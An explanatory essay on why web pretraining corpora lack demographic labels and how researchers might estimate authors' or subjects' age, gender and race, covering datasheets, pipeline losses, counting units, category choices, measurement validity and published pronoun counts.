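# Assigning demographic groups to raw web text, and what the difficulty means for measuring fairness in training data

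## Why web corpora come without group labels

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers adjust the model to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. A web corpus is a collection of text extracted from web pages for pretraining, and most open ones start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages.

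A model picks up its facts, its phrasing and many of its assumptions about people from its training text. Knowing how much of that text comes from groups such as women, people over 65 or people living in Africa would help in judging whether the model is likely to serve some groups worse than others. Corpus builders rarely have this information, because web pages seldom record much about their authors and the builders strip out a good part of what the pages do record.

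### The datasheet question

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers a fixed list of questions about how the data was made and what it contains. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with datasheets. For data that relates to people, one of the questions is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" A subpopulation here is a group of people defined by some attribute. If the dataset does identify subpopulations, its creators should describe how and give each group's share. The question is meant to help prospective users judge whether the data suits their task.

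Gebru and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials. Trials with too little diversity among their participants led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for some groups by age, sex and race, and in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to make results available by subpopulation. Trials can report results this way because staff record each participant's age and sex at enrolment, whereas a web crawler collects pages without any such record.

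*Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), the datasheet for a corpus of the same name from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), says that people probably wrote many of the texts but that "in the vast majority of cases authorship information is unavailable", let alone data on subpopulations. It leaves the statistics to future work. The full paper on the corpus, also titled *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), repeats this answer word for word.

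The Pile, an earlier corpus from the research group EleutherAI, combines 22 sources. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) addressed separately whether each source identifies subpopulations. They did not know to what extent the Common Crawl part, about 55 million pages, identifies them, "although we expect that it does". They confirmed that the medical papers include studies of race, gender and religion, which shows what the texts discuss but not who wrote them.

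Books might seem easier, since a book normally has a name on the cover. BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that Google used to train its influential BERT model, had almost no documentation until Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for it after the fact. Their answer was a plain no. The files have no author field, and the 16 genre folders group books rather than authors. They could not even count the authors, and had to estimate the number from the ratio of authors to free books on the site that the books came from. They arrived at about 3,490. (The calculation swaps two digits in the number of books; with the right number, 7,185, it gives about 3,200.)

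DCLM, a 2024 corpus that also starts from Common Crawl, identifies no subpopulations either, because it is unclear how anyone would divide raw web text into them. This is a more basic difficulty than Dolma's, which is missing information about authorship. A researcher could supply that information by tracking down who wrote each text, but someone would first have to decide which groups the labels should distinguish.

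Newer corpora are larger but still lack group labels. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced Dolma 3 Mix, which contains 5.9 trillion tokens (words or word fragments that a model handles as single units) of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The dataset card for *Dolma 3 Pool*, the larger Ai2 collection behind the mix, lists its sources, starting with 9.67 billion web pages, but does not mention subpopulations. Details of the processing are in a separate code repository. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models on the mix and released code that identifies the documents a model had been trained on at any saved state. Researchers can therefore find out exactly which documents went into a model without learning who wrote them.

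Other recent corpora are sorted by other properties. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of text selected because it is in the public domain or openly licensed. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 language-script pairs. Of these properties, language comes closest to a group label, meaning a record attached to a document that identifies the subpopulation of a person connected with it. But the link is loose, because for many of the smaller languages in FineWeb2, almost all the text relates to the Bible or Wikipedia. A translated page of scripture is evidence that the language has a written form, but it reveals very little about what its speakers write online, or whether they write online at all.

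### From a crawled page to a training document

Some of the missing information was originally on the page. The two Dolma papers describe their processing in enough detail to trace a page through it. An invented example is a post about a knee operation on a retired nurse's personal blog. Her name is at the top. A sidebar that appears on every page of the blog has her photograph and two lines giving her age and home town. At the bottom are a menu and her e-mail address.

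Common Crawl stores each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. By early 2024 its archive held over 250 billion pages, collected in periodic snapshots, of which Soldaini and colleagues used about a quarter. The first processing step, text extraction, converts the HTML to plain text. This removes photographs and the tags that, on many sites, identify the author's name and the date. The name remains only as a line of text with nothing to mark it as the author's.

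A classifier then scores each page for English. Dropping pages that scored below 0.5 removed 61.7% of the data by size. The nurse's post passes this filter. The same software also deletes paragraphs that recur across batches of pages. This removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation elements. The blog's sidebar could be deleted too if several of the blog's pages land in the same batch. These steps alone cut the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

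Soldaini and colleagues then remove repeat copies of the same web address (53.2% of documents) and of the same text (14.9% of the remainder). They also apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for selecting text good enough to keep. One of their rules deletes every paragraph that does not end in a punctuation mark, so it would delete the nurse's byline, which is only a name. Other builders rely on a classifier. DCLM-Baseline, which Ai2 reused for its OLMo 2 models, consists of the top 10% of pages by such a score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). When a page is removed, all the clues it contains are lost, and whether this happens more often to some groups than to others would have to be tested separately.

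The next filters detect toxic sentences and personal details. They replace the nurse's e-mail address with a placeholder, and would have removed the whole page if it had contained six or more e-mail addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. Names in running text stay, because the search covers only those three kinds of detail. A last round of deduplication removes repeated paragraphs, which make up 18.7% of all paragraphs in the web portion. Soldaini and colleagues give the example of "the byline under all articles by the same author".

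The corpus keeps mostly the nurse's prose. If she wrote "at seventy-one I heal slowly", that sentence is still there. The corpus also keeps the page's URL as the document's identifier, which may well contain the name of the blog. A researcher can use the URL to find the page in Common Crawl's files and recover the original HTML, including the byline and the sidebar. The losses in Dolma are therefore largely reversible, but reversing them means going through the raw archive again.

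The Pile's makers removed all metadata, including details that could link a text to information about its author. In the European Parliament's proceedings, for example, each speech originally had a tag with the speaker's identification number, language and name, which was enough to look up a politician's sex, age and country in a public register. Biderman and colleagues kept only the surname from this tag.

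Later pipelines add much other information to each document. A preview of an enriched copy of Dolma 3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, shows these fields: the crawl, URL and date, scores for language and quality, and probabilities for 24 topics and 24 formats. It shows no field for the author or their demographic group. Two of the formats are the personal blog and the personal "about" page, so a researcher could at least find pages where people are likely to describe themselves.

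### What an audit looks like when labels exist

Checking the fairness of a labelled dataset begins with counting rows. Gebru and colleagues cite a well-known audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. To find this out, the auditors needed to know the right answer for each photograph and the group to which the person belonged.

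Suppose an employer tests a CV-screening program on 1,000 qualified past applicants and has a record of each one's gender.

| Group | Applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Women | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

Women make up 30% of the rows, and the program wrongly rejects them three times as often as men. Without the record of gender, the employer can see only the overall error rate of 8%. A program could have that rate if it treated everyone alike, or if it made all 80 of its mistakes on women, which would put their error rate at 27% and the men's at zero.

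A web corpus lacks both a record of gender and the right answers. Pretraining doesn't need those answers, because its target is the next token in the text. Nobody has to annotate anything, which is a large part of why corpora of trillions of tokens are affordable. But without right answers, an auditor has no errors to compare inside the corpus. An auditor can at most count each group's share of the text, the equivalent of the "Applicants" column. Error rates have to come from a trained model's behaviour on some task.

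Labeling all 9.67 billion web pages in the Dolma 3 pool by hand, at a minute each, would take about 80,000 years of full-time work. But a random sample of 2,500 pages is enough to estimate a group's share to within about two percentage points, if the reader can label every page in the sample.

The plan fails on that condition, because someone reading a page about carburettors usually cannot tell who wrote it. Suppose readers can identify the author's gender on 500 of the 2,500 pages, and women wrote 150 of those. Women's share of the identified pages is 30%. Their share of the whole sample could be as low as 6%, if men wrote all the other 2,000 pages, or as high as 86%, if women did. A bigger sample would not narrow this range, since it would contain the same proportion of unidentified pages. The 30% may not hold for the rest, because people who mention their gender in passing probably differ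 from people who do not, at least in what they write about.

Researchers who still want a figure use a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the missing group label, such as a pronoun, a name or a feature of dialect. The nurse's post might include a stated age, a first name in the URL and a mention of "my husband". A guess based on any of these can be wrong, since a man may also have a husband and the name in the URL may not be the writer's. Gebru and colleagues allow for such guesses elsewhere in their list, where they ask whether the dataset's creators observed the data directly, took it from people's own reports or inferred it. Their examples of inference include "model-based guesses for age or language". If the data was reported or inferred, they also ask whether anyone checked it, and how.

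## Whose membership is being asked about, and in which groups

The retired nurse's post offers clues to her age and gender. Suppose it also describes her surgeon, a man of forty. The post's author is then a woman over 65 and one of its subjects is a man under 65, so which groups it counts towards depends on which person the auditor means. Before choosing a proxy, the auditor has to decide whose membership matters, how to add up documents, and what makes someone a member of a group.

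### The people connected with a document

A text has an author and may have subjects, the people it is about. It may also quote people, address a particular readership and appear on a site that an organisation runs. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates three of these roles: the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. For its test set, paid online workers rewrote lines of conversation to make the gender of the person in one role clear. For example, "I went for a coffee with my friend" doesn't show that the friend is a woman, but adding "and her dog" does.

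A classifier trained only on speakers correctly identified the gender of 78% of speakers but only 47% of subjects, where guessing would give 50%, so a tolerable label for authors can be useless for subjects. A classifier trained on subjects transferred better, scoring 70% on subjects and 68% on speakers. The 78% probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the test sentences came from people who were trying to make the speaker's gender obvious. On restaurant reviews, a classifier for all three roles identified the writer's gender about 70% of the time.

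Counting pronouns would assign a biography of a woman to women even if a man wrote it. Dinan and colleagues used Wikipedia text in which over 80% of the examples were about men and the authors' gender was unknown. They assigned the missing author labels at random and switched them between passes through the data so that the classifier would not learn to favor either gender. That is reasonable for training a classifier, but it would not help an auditor count authors by gender. To get real labels, an auditor would need each article's edit history and a rule for dividing the article among its many editors, such as a person who drafted it, another who corrected a date and a program that repaired the links.

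On a company's page, the author may be an employee or someone at an agency, and the page rarely identifies which. The company, as publisher, has a location but no age or gender, so only some group labels apply to it. Auditors will meet this case often because organisations run many websites.

A translation has an author who decided what to say and a translator who chose the words. Dinan and colleagues cite earlier research in which translations seemed to come from older and more male speakers than the originals. Guessing a demographic group from a translation's style could therefore give the wrong answer for both the author and the translator. Biderman and colleagues treat each language version of a text in the Pile's European Parliament records as a separate document, so one politician's speech can be counted several times.

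Forum threads usually have several authors. The Pile stores each Hacker News conversation as one document, and each Stack Exchange document holds a question with up to three answers. Suppose that women write a quarter of all posts, that every document has four posts and that people join threads at random. Then 68% of documents contain at least one post by a woman, while women wrote most of the posts in only 5%. The 25%, 68% and 5% figures are all correct, and a reader who sees "documents from women" in a datasheet could take it to mean any of them.

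Machine-generated text may have no human author. The Pile includes about a million documents of mathematics problems that a program at the AI company DeepMind generated. People wrote the program, but their age or gender tells us next to nothing about the problems. Text from a language model is harder to classify, because a person may have written the request and edited the result. An auditor needs a category for "no human author", or the proxy will assign these pages to a group anyway. One of Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, trained to predict the gender of the person being addressed, labeled nearly every test sentence masculine. A similar default in an audit would count machine-written pages as men's writing.

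In the Pile's datasheet, the answers for books and court opinions, like the one for medical papers, concern the subjects of the text. Biderman and colleagues reason that mathematics and physics preprints seldom involve human data and so probably seldom identify subpopulations, and they see no reason to think that the computer code does. These answers don't address which groups the researchers who wrote the preprints, or the programmers who wrote the code, belong to. The wording of the datasheet question allows this because it doesn't specify whose membership is meant.

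In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) offer a more orderly way to plan such an analysis, based on three questions: who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. The first question covers whether people appear at all, for example through personal details, and then their social characteristics, for which the evidence includes pronouns, dialect and identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "woman" or "elderly"). The second covers topics, sensitive material such as violence, and provenance, meaning where and when the text originated. For the third, a trial on C4, an English web corpus, found that words for old age tended to occur with words such as "dementia". A count of older people alone would miss that pattern, which is a possible source of representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is depicted or left out.

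Crossing every characteristic with every kind of content would produce far too many results, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the most general questions. They give priority to age, gender and race or ethnicity in connection with sensitive content. They also ask analysts to record whether each figure comes from the text itself or from a classifier's prediction, which may carry the classifier's biases. Both pronouns and dialect come under "who" in this plan, although a pronoun usually describes a subject and a dialect usually belongs to a writer or a person quoted. For anyone interested in authors, each result should therefore also state which of these roles the person has in the text.

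### Counting authors, pages or words

Even once the role is settled, a group's share depends on what is counted. Suppose a small corpus has ten authors, five of them women. Nine of the authors wrote 10 pages each, and the tenth, a man, wrote 910. The women's pages average 2,000 words and the men's 500, and the builders prefer the women's pages, so they include them twice in training.

| Unit | Women | Everyone | Women's share |
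|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Pages | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Words | 100,000 | 575,000 | 17% |
| Words used in training | 200,000 | 675,000 | 30% |

The last row is realistic in one respect, since the Pile's makers deliberately gave some sources extra weight. The words used in training are the most relevant unit for judging what a model learned from. The share of authors is more relevant to who gets to publish on the web. Counting pages is mainly convenient, because a random sample of documents gives their share directly, while the share of authors requires knowing which pages have the same author.

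A large gap between a group's share of authors and its share of pages is also a sign that the page share is fragile. If a filter removed the prolific man's pages, women's share of pages would jump from 5% to 56% with no new pages by women. An auditor who had reported only the share of authors or only the share of pages would have trouble explaining the change.

### Age

Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) distinguish three meanings of age in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey of research on language and social groups. Chronological age is the number of years since birth, biological age is physical maturity, and social age depends on life events. Two forty-year-olds may differ in social age if one has teenage children and the other has just gone back to university. Most studies use chronological age, probably because it is easier to record.

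A chronological age also needs a date, because authors may be much older when a crawler collects a page than when they wrote it. The Pile includes books published before 1919, so an author who was twenty in 1918 would have been 122 when the Pile's makers collected the text in 2020. Age at writing is normally the better choice for a corpus, because the text reflects the writer's life and language at that time.

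Many web pages carry no reliable date. Biderman and colleagues do not know how old the earliest material in the Pile's Common Crawl portion is. Without a date, whether an author's age at writing can be recovered depends on how she mentions it. The nurse's "at seventy-one I heal slowly" gives her age whatever the year was, but "I was born in 1955" gives an age only if the year of writing is known. The crawl date sets an upper limit on that age. If a crawler collected the page in 2024, the author was at most 69 when she wrote it, but she may have written it in 2005, when she was about fifty.

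Researchers usually sort ages into bands, but the bands differ between studies. Nguyen and colleagues describe work on a well-known collection of blogs that used bands of 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, and dropped bloggers of ages in between, such as 30, to make the groups easier to tell apart. A shared task in 2014 used five bands, ending with 65 and over. Other studies used a single cutoff of 18, 30 or 40. A share for "over 40" cannot be converted into a share for "over 65" without the original ages. It is safer to store exact ages where available and form the bands afterwards.

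Old pages make it even harder to infer age from language. Nguyen and colleagues note that some smileys are more common among younger Twitter users. People may use fewer of them as they grow older, or this generation may keep using them for life. Data from a single moment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. This matters for a web corpus because the blogs in that collection date from 2004. If the teenagers who wrote them kept their slang, the same words on a page written in 2026 would suggest an author in their late thirties.

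### Gender

A record of someone's gender may describe their own identity, their legal sex or how they appear to others. These agree for most people, but they can differ. A trans woman's passport may still list her as male while strangers see her as a woman, and an old article about her may use "he". An auditor who counts pronouns would measure how other people referred to her when the text was written.

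Data from people who answered a form can be just as unclear. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts while adapting the datasheet to medical data. One expert described having to ask the data provider whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own description. The adapted datasheet includes questions about who assigned each category (for instance, the patient or an investigator), what classification they used, and whether a person can have the record changed later. People whose writing is in a web corpus have no such chance to correct a record, since nobody asked them which groups they belong to.

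The word "gender" also has linguistic meanings. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists grammatical, referential, lexical and social gender, and notes that researchers often leave their definition implicit. Grammatical gender is the sorting of nouns into classes, as in French. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", and referential gender concerns the person a word refers to. Only social gender, which covers roles, expression and identity, is close to what people usually mean when they ask about subpopulations, though the other kinds may be evidence for it.

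Outward presentation is a matter of degree. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) draws on research in which people inferred gender from voice, face and movement, and examines whether apparently neutral descriptions of a body also carry gender associations. If they do, a text can convey gender without using the words "man" or "woman". A proxy based on impressions needs a cut-off, and moving it changes the count even though nobody's identity has changed.

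Much research has avoided these choices by assuming only two gender categories. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) reviewed 150 papers on language processing that mention gender and found that only 5.6% explicitly modelled it as including non-binary identities. According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), most work on gender bias still compares cisgender women and men, while research on other people is treated as a separate topic.

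Adding a third category does not necessarily solve the problem. Dinan and colleagues used four labels: masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. "Neutral" covered non-binary characters but also things with no gender by definition, such as a magic tree, so counting "neutral" texts could not show what share of texts are about non-binary people. They acknowledge that non-binary identities need more careful treatment. An auditor would need separate labels for a person who is neither a woman nor a man, a person whose gender is unknown, and a text with no person in it.

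*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) repeats advice from earlier work to define gender explicitly in the research question and to avoid using it as a variable unless necessary. For a corpus audit, a workable definition might be "the gender that the author states, on this page or elsewhere on the same site". This definition leaves most authors unlabelled, but it is clear what the remaining labels mean.

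### Race and ethnicity

Race and ethnicity are harder still, because the categories differ between countries and change over time. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) describes race as a social construction, with categories that were shaped by historical events and political power and could have turned out differently. The paper adds that race is still real, because people and institutions act on it. Race also has several dimensions, since how people identify themselves, how strangers see them and what an official wrote down can all differ.

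Hanna and colleagues take their main example from the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS treated Black defendants worse than white ones. Its analysis relied on records from a Florida sheriff's office that classed people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. These categories resemble those of the US census, except that they treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and omit Pacific Islanders. One of the reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified individuals. A sociologist who studied imprisonment in Wisconsin told them that a person's recorded race can change from one record to another, even within a single jurisdiction.

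For web text, the choice between self-identified and perceived race should depend on the purpose. How authors identify themselves matters for finding out whose experience a corpus contains, but how others see them may matter more for studying discrimination, because people discriminate based on what they perceive. Readers of a web page often cannot see the author, so perceived race is whatever they infer from a name, a photograph or a way of writing, and text extraction removes the photograph.

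No single census scheme fits a corpus drawn from the whole world. A writer in Lagos whom a US form would class as Black may never describe herself that way, and may consider her ethnic group much more important. Díaz and colleagues point out that Hispanic surnames are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so a list of surnames would group writers from Manila with writers from Mexico City. They also cite research suggesting that a list of words for disability would look different today from one drawn up thirty years ago, so applying an old list to new pages, or a new list to old pages, would miss people.

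In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, while one that uses racial categories relies on classes that society built to be unequal. They proposed letting an algorithm find "race-like" groups from patterns of residential segregation instead of using the official categories. Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject this solution. They argue that segregated housing is only one setting in which race matters, and that people will read the new groups as race whatever the researchers call them. Customers of genetic testing companies likewise read ancestry results as race, despite geneticists' warnings. I expect people would do the same with clusters of web authors who write alike.

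### Combinations of groups

Totals for single attributes do not determine the share of people who belong to two groups at once. If women wrote 50% of a corpus and people over 65 wrote 10%, women over 65 could have written anywhere from none of it to 10%. A datasheet that reports the two totals separately could look acceptable even if the corpus contained nothing by older women.

One attribute can also distort the measurement of another. Nguyen and colleagues report that some features typical of men's writing become more common with age, so men tend to sound older than they are. Men and women are also unevenly spread across age groups on blogs and Twitter. A study of age that ignores gender may therefore mistake gender differences for age differences.

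Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Five age bands, three gender categories and six racial categories make 90 combinations. In a random sample of 2,500 labelled pages, a combination that makes up 1% of the corpus would contribute about 25 pages, and the margin of error around its estimated share would run from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Groups shrink even in collections of well-documented people. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks up named authors' gender and race in Wikidata, a public database of facts. One sample in its appendix has 6,098 entries for white men and 847 for Black women. Few bloggers would have a Wikidata entry, so an auditor of web text has much less demographic information to use. It makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, based on a known risk, and to sample more heavily for them.

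### Whether a measurement captures the group

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow tests from the social sciences for checking how well a measurement captures the idea it stands for. They call the idea a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalisation. One of their examples is a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The construct was need for care, and the operationalisation was the cost of care. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to treatment, and only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

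A measurement should be reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs each time. It should also have construct validity, meaning that its results are meaningful and useful as measurements of the concept it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies these criteria to language models that grade other models' answers, links unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. Averaging over billions of pages will largely cancel random errors but not systematic ones, so validity is the greater worry in a large corpus.

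Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of personal blog pages were written by people aged 65 or over, and counts the pages whose author states an age in that range. The table shows how each aspect applies to this procedure.

| Aspect | What it asks | Applied to stated age |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Is the result plausible? | A share of 60% would suggest that the search also matches obituaries. |
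| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It misses every older author who does not mention age. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | The auditor can compare it with birth years on profile pages. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct? | People may state their age mostly when they write about health, so the count may follow that topic. |
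| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | The pages it finds should mention grandchildren more often than other pages do. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe? | Older authors should use "we" more often, as earlier studies found. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Builders might add pages about retirement, which would raise the count without adding many older authors. |

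The content row is the most damaging. The procedure finds a minimum, and the true share could be many times higher. An auditor can estimate how much the procedure misses by checking it on blogs whose writers' ages are known from another source. This works only if people who publish a birth year mention their age in posts about as often as those who don't.

Inferring age from writing style instead of using stated age would cover more pages but weaken discriminant validity. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal writing and older authorship often go together in ordinary text. A classifier could therefore detect formality but appear to detect age, and testing it on more ordinary text would not expose the mistake. The study instead gave six language models texts by people of known age whose writing style ran against the stereotype for that age. An auditor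 could do the same with formal essays by teenagers and chatty posts by pensioners.

For race and gender, an auditor must also say which understanding of each the procedure follows. Jacobs and Wallach call both "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what they are. They ask researchers to state which view they have adopted, but don't require agreement on one view before anyone measures anything, as some research traditions would. This seems the right standard, as agreement is unlikely to come soon. They prefer that people report their own race and gender, and warn that inferring them is likely to cause harm even when researchers take care. Self-reports can also contain errors that bias comparisons between groups. On dating sites, they note, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more.

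### Fixed categories

Using the same categories in every audit lets readers compare corpora and lets builders check whether a new filter changed a group's share, such as the share of authors over 65. Another reason to use established categories is that US anti-discrimination law protects people by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability, so evidence that ignores these categories may be of little use in showing discrimination. Hanna and colleagues criticise racial classification, but they think it would be a grave error to replace the existing categories with inferred ones, because the inequality follows the existing ones.

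The first objection to standard demographic categories concerns who chose them. Hanna and colleagues trace racial statistics to states and scientists that used them to justify slavery, colonial rule and eugenics, and they want researchers to ask who is classifying whom, and for what purpose. Categories can also cause harm without bad intentions. Jacobs and Wallach describe a website that refuses to create an account until the user picks "Male" or "Female". Everyone in its records therefore appears to fit one of two categories, and an analyst who sees only the records might conclude that two are enough. Díaz and colleagues provide no standard list of identities, because identities and the words for them change.

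Part of this disagreement disappears if auditors collect detail first and group it later. They can keep a stated age in years, or the words people use for their own ethnicity, and then report totals under a published scheme such as a particular year's census. Others can then regroup the same records under another scheme, which they couldn't do with records marked only "Other". This works only if people have described themselves. A classifier that infers race from a surname produces only the categories its makers gave it, so auditors have no finer detail to regroup, and the objection to imposed identities still fully applies.

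## Counting the people a text mentions

The simplest proxy is a list of words. An auditor counts how often a corpus uses "she", "he", "elderly" or "Muslim" and treats the totals as a rough picture of the people it mentions. This method needs no classifier and no information about who runs the website.

The totals cover the people a text mentions, not the people who wrote it. The retired nurse calls her surgeon "he" and herself "I", so her post adds to the count for men but not to the count for women. Writers are often missed this way, because English first-person pronouns have no gender and most web pages contain one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports first-person pronouns in roughly 70% of the English documents used to train Meta's model of that name.

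### From a word list to a count

A pronoun list is short, and for women it usually contains "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". A list of identity terms takes more work to compile. Meta used one called HolisticBias, which has more than 500 terms in about a dozen categories, such as religion and age. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) describes how the company compiled it. Researchers chose sample terms, used an algorithm to find similar words, and then asked policy experts, civil rights experts and people with many different identities to suggest additions and raise objections. They wanted words that people use for themselves, and terms more specific than "Asian".

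Next, a program splits every document into words, so that "he" does not match the middle of "when". It usually converts everything to lower case, so that "She" and "she" count as the same word. But this can remove the only difference between the word "Black" in "a Black neighbourhood" and "black" in "a black car".

The program can then count every occurrence of a term, or count each document once if it contains the term. Suppose the nurse writes "he" nine times about her surgeon and "she" once about a receptionist. Counting occurrences gives nine to one, while counting documents gives one to one. Document counts prevent a single long text from dominating, but long texts match almost every term. The longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024, *What's in My Big Data?*), probably contains nearly every term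 on any list. A corpus of short pages will therefore show lower percentages than a corpus of long ones, even if both are about the same people.

### Published pronoun counts

Díaz and colleagues counted pronouns in C4 to demonstrate their framework. They found just under 50 million female pronouns and about 80 million male ones, or about 1.6 male pronouns for each female one. They gave no figure for non-binary pronouns because they could not reliably tell singular "they" from plural. For example, "They said they would be late" could refer to one person or several. The researchers expected singular "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe" to be extremely rare.

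These totals are surprisingly small. C4 has about 365 million documents, so 130 million pronouns is roughly one for every three documents. In another sample of Common Crawl, *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, found a male pronoun in 48% of documents. The C4 totals are probably low because Díaz and colleagues kept only the 20 words in each document with the highest TF-IDF scores. A word scores high if it is frequent in that document but rare elsewhere. "He" is common everywhere, so it would make the top 20 only in documents that use it very often.

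The same shortcut would explain their figure for old-age terms, about 110,000 uses, or one for every 3,300 documents. *ROBBIE* found the word "elderly" alone in about one document in 96, so the 110,000 figure is not good evidence that the web hardly mentions older people.

Developers have more often counted documents. Google did this for PaLM in 2022, and Soldaini and colleagues note that the reports on its successor, PaLM 2, and on Llama 2 contain similar statistics. The table gives the share of documents with at least one pronoun of each kind. The PaLM figures are those reported in *ROBBIE*.

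| Corpus | She | He | They | He-documents per she-document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM training data | 14% | 30% | 41% | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 training data (English) | 21% | 38% | 65% | 1.8 |
| Common Crawl sample | 27% | 48% | 71% | 1.8 |
| English Wikipedia | 14% | 39% | 34% | 2.7 |
| Hacker News | 7% | 27% | 60% | 3.8 |

The figures in the Llama 2 row are converted from Meta's table, which gives 28% for "she" and 51% for "he" as shares of the 75% of documents that contain any pronoun from the three groups. Reading those percentages as shares of the whole corpus would overstate both by a third. The "they" column includes plurals, so it cannot be used to estimate how often texts mention non-binary people.

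The ratio in the last column is easier to compare across corpora than the percentages, because document length affects its numerator and denominator similarly. The ratio is close to two in all three collections dominated by web text. It is higher on Hacker News, a technology news site, which suggests that a dataset builder can shift the balance considerably by choosing different sources.

Detailed tables like these seem to be rare for recent models. The chip company NVIDIA gives coarser figures in the documentation for some of its models. It reports that over 85% of samples in datasets such as CC-News, a collection of news pages, make no explicit mention of age, gender or ethnicity. In Common Crawl and CC-News, "male" appears much more often than "female", and "White" is the most common ethnic term. The evaluation used 3,000 samples per dataset, so on average fewer than 450 of them contained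 any such term. In another statement, NVIDIA gives the share without explicit mentions as about 97% to 99% for datasets such as financial reasoning data collected from the web. Nearly half of ordinary web pages contain "he", "him" or "his", so neither figure can count pronouns as mentions of gender, at least for such pages.

### Searching a corpus too large to read

Counting words on a laptop is easy until the corpus runs to terabytes. In "What's In My Big Data?", Elazar and colleagues introduced WIMBD, a set of tools that can analyse more than 35 terabytes on a single large server. They applied it to ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

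WIMBD has a counting tool and a search tool. The counting tool divides the corpus into pieces, counts each piece in parallel and adds up the results. This gives exact totals for a fixed list of pronouns. When there are too many possible values to hold in memory, as with ten-word sequences, the tool stores a short code for each sequence instead. Two sequences occasionally get the same code, so those totals are approximate.

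The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents with both "surgeon" and "she", the tool compares two lists instead of rereading the corpus. An auditor can then open the matching documents and check whether they are about women surgeons.

WIMBD also found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus made to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, are duplicates. If a site copied one woman's biography across 500 pages, those pages would count as 500 documents that mention a woman. Counts made before deduplication therefore aren't comparable with counts made after it.

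Elazar and colleagues then scored the sentiment of sentences containing words for gender, religion or race. Most terms appeared in neutral or slightly positive sentences, but sentences with "black" were more negative in every corpus they tested. An earlier analysis of the Pile had found slightly negative sentiment for most terms. Elazar and colleagues think the difference comes from the method, since the earlier analysis scored only the words most often found near each term, while theirs scored whole sentences. If so, small positive or negative scores are weak evidence of how a corpus portrays a group.

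In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used WIMBD to study gender and work in Dolma. They searched for 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted the male and female words in every sentence that named the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 85%. Women's share was generally lower in the text than in US employment statistics.

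Thaler and colleagues summarised the imbalance by measuring how far each occupation was from an even split. A score of 0 means that half the gendered words are female and half are male, and 0.5 means that they are all of one gender. The average was 0.25, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25. Construction jobs scored 0.37 and healthcare support jobs 0.01. The researchers suggest that the healthcare support score is low not because of equality but because text mentions women less overall, which pulls even typically female occupations towards an even split.

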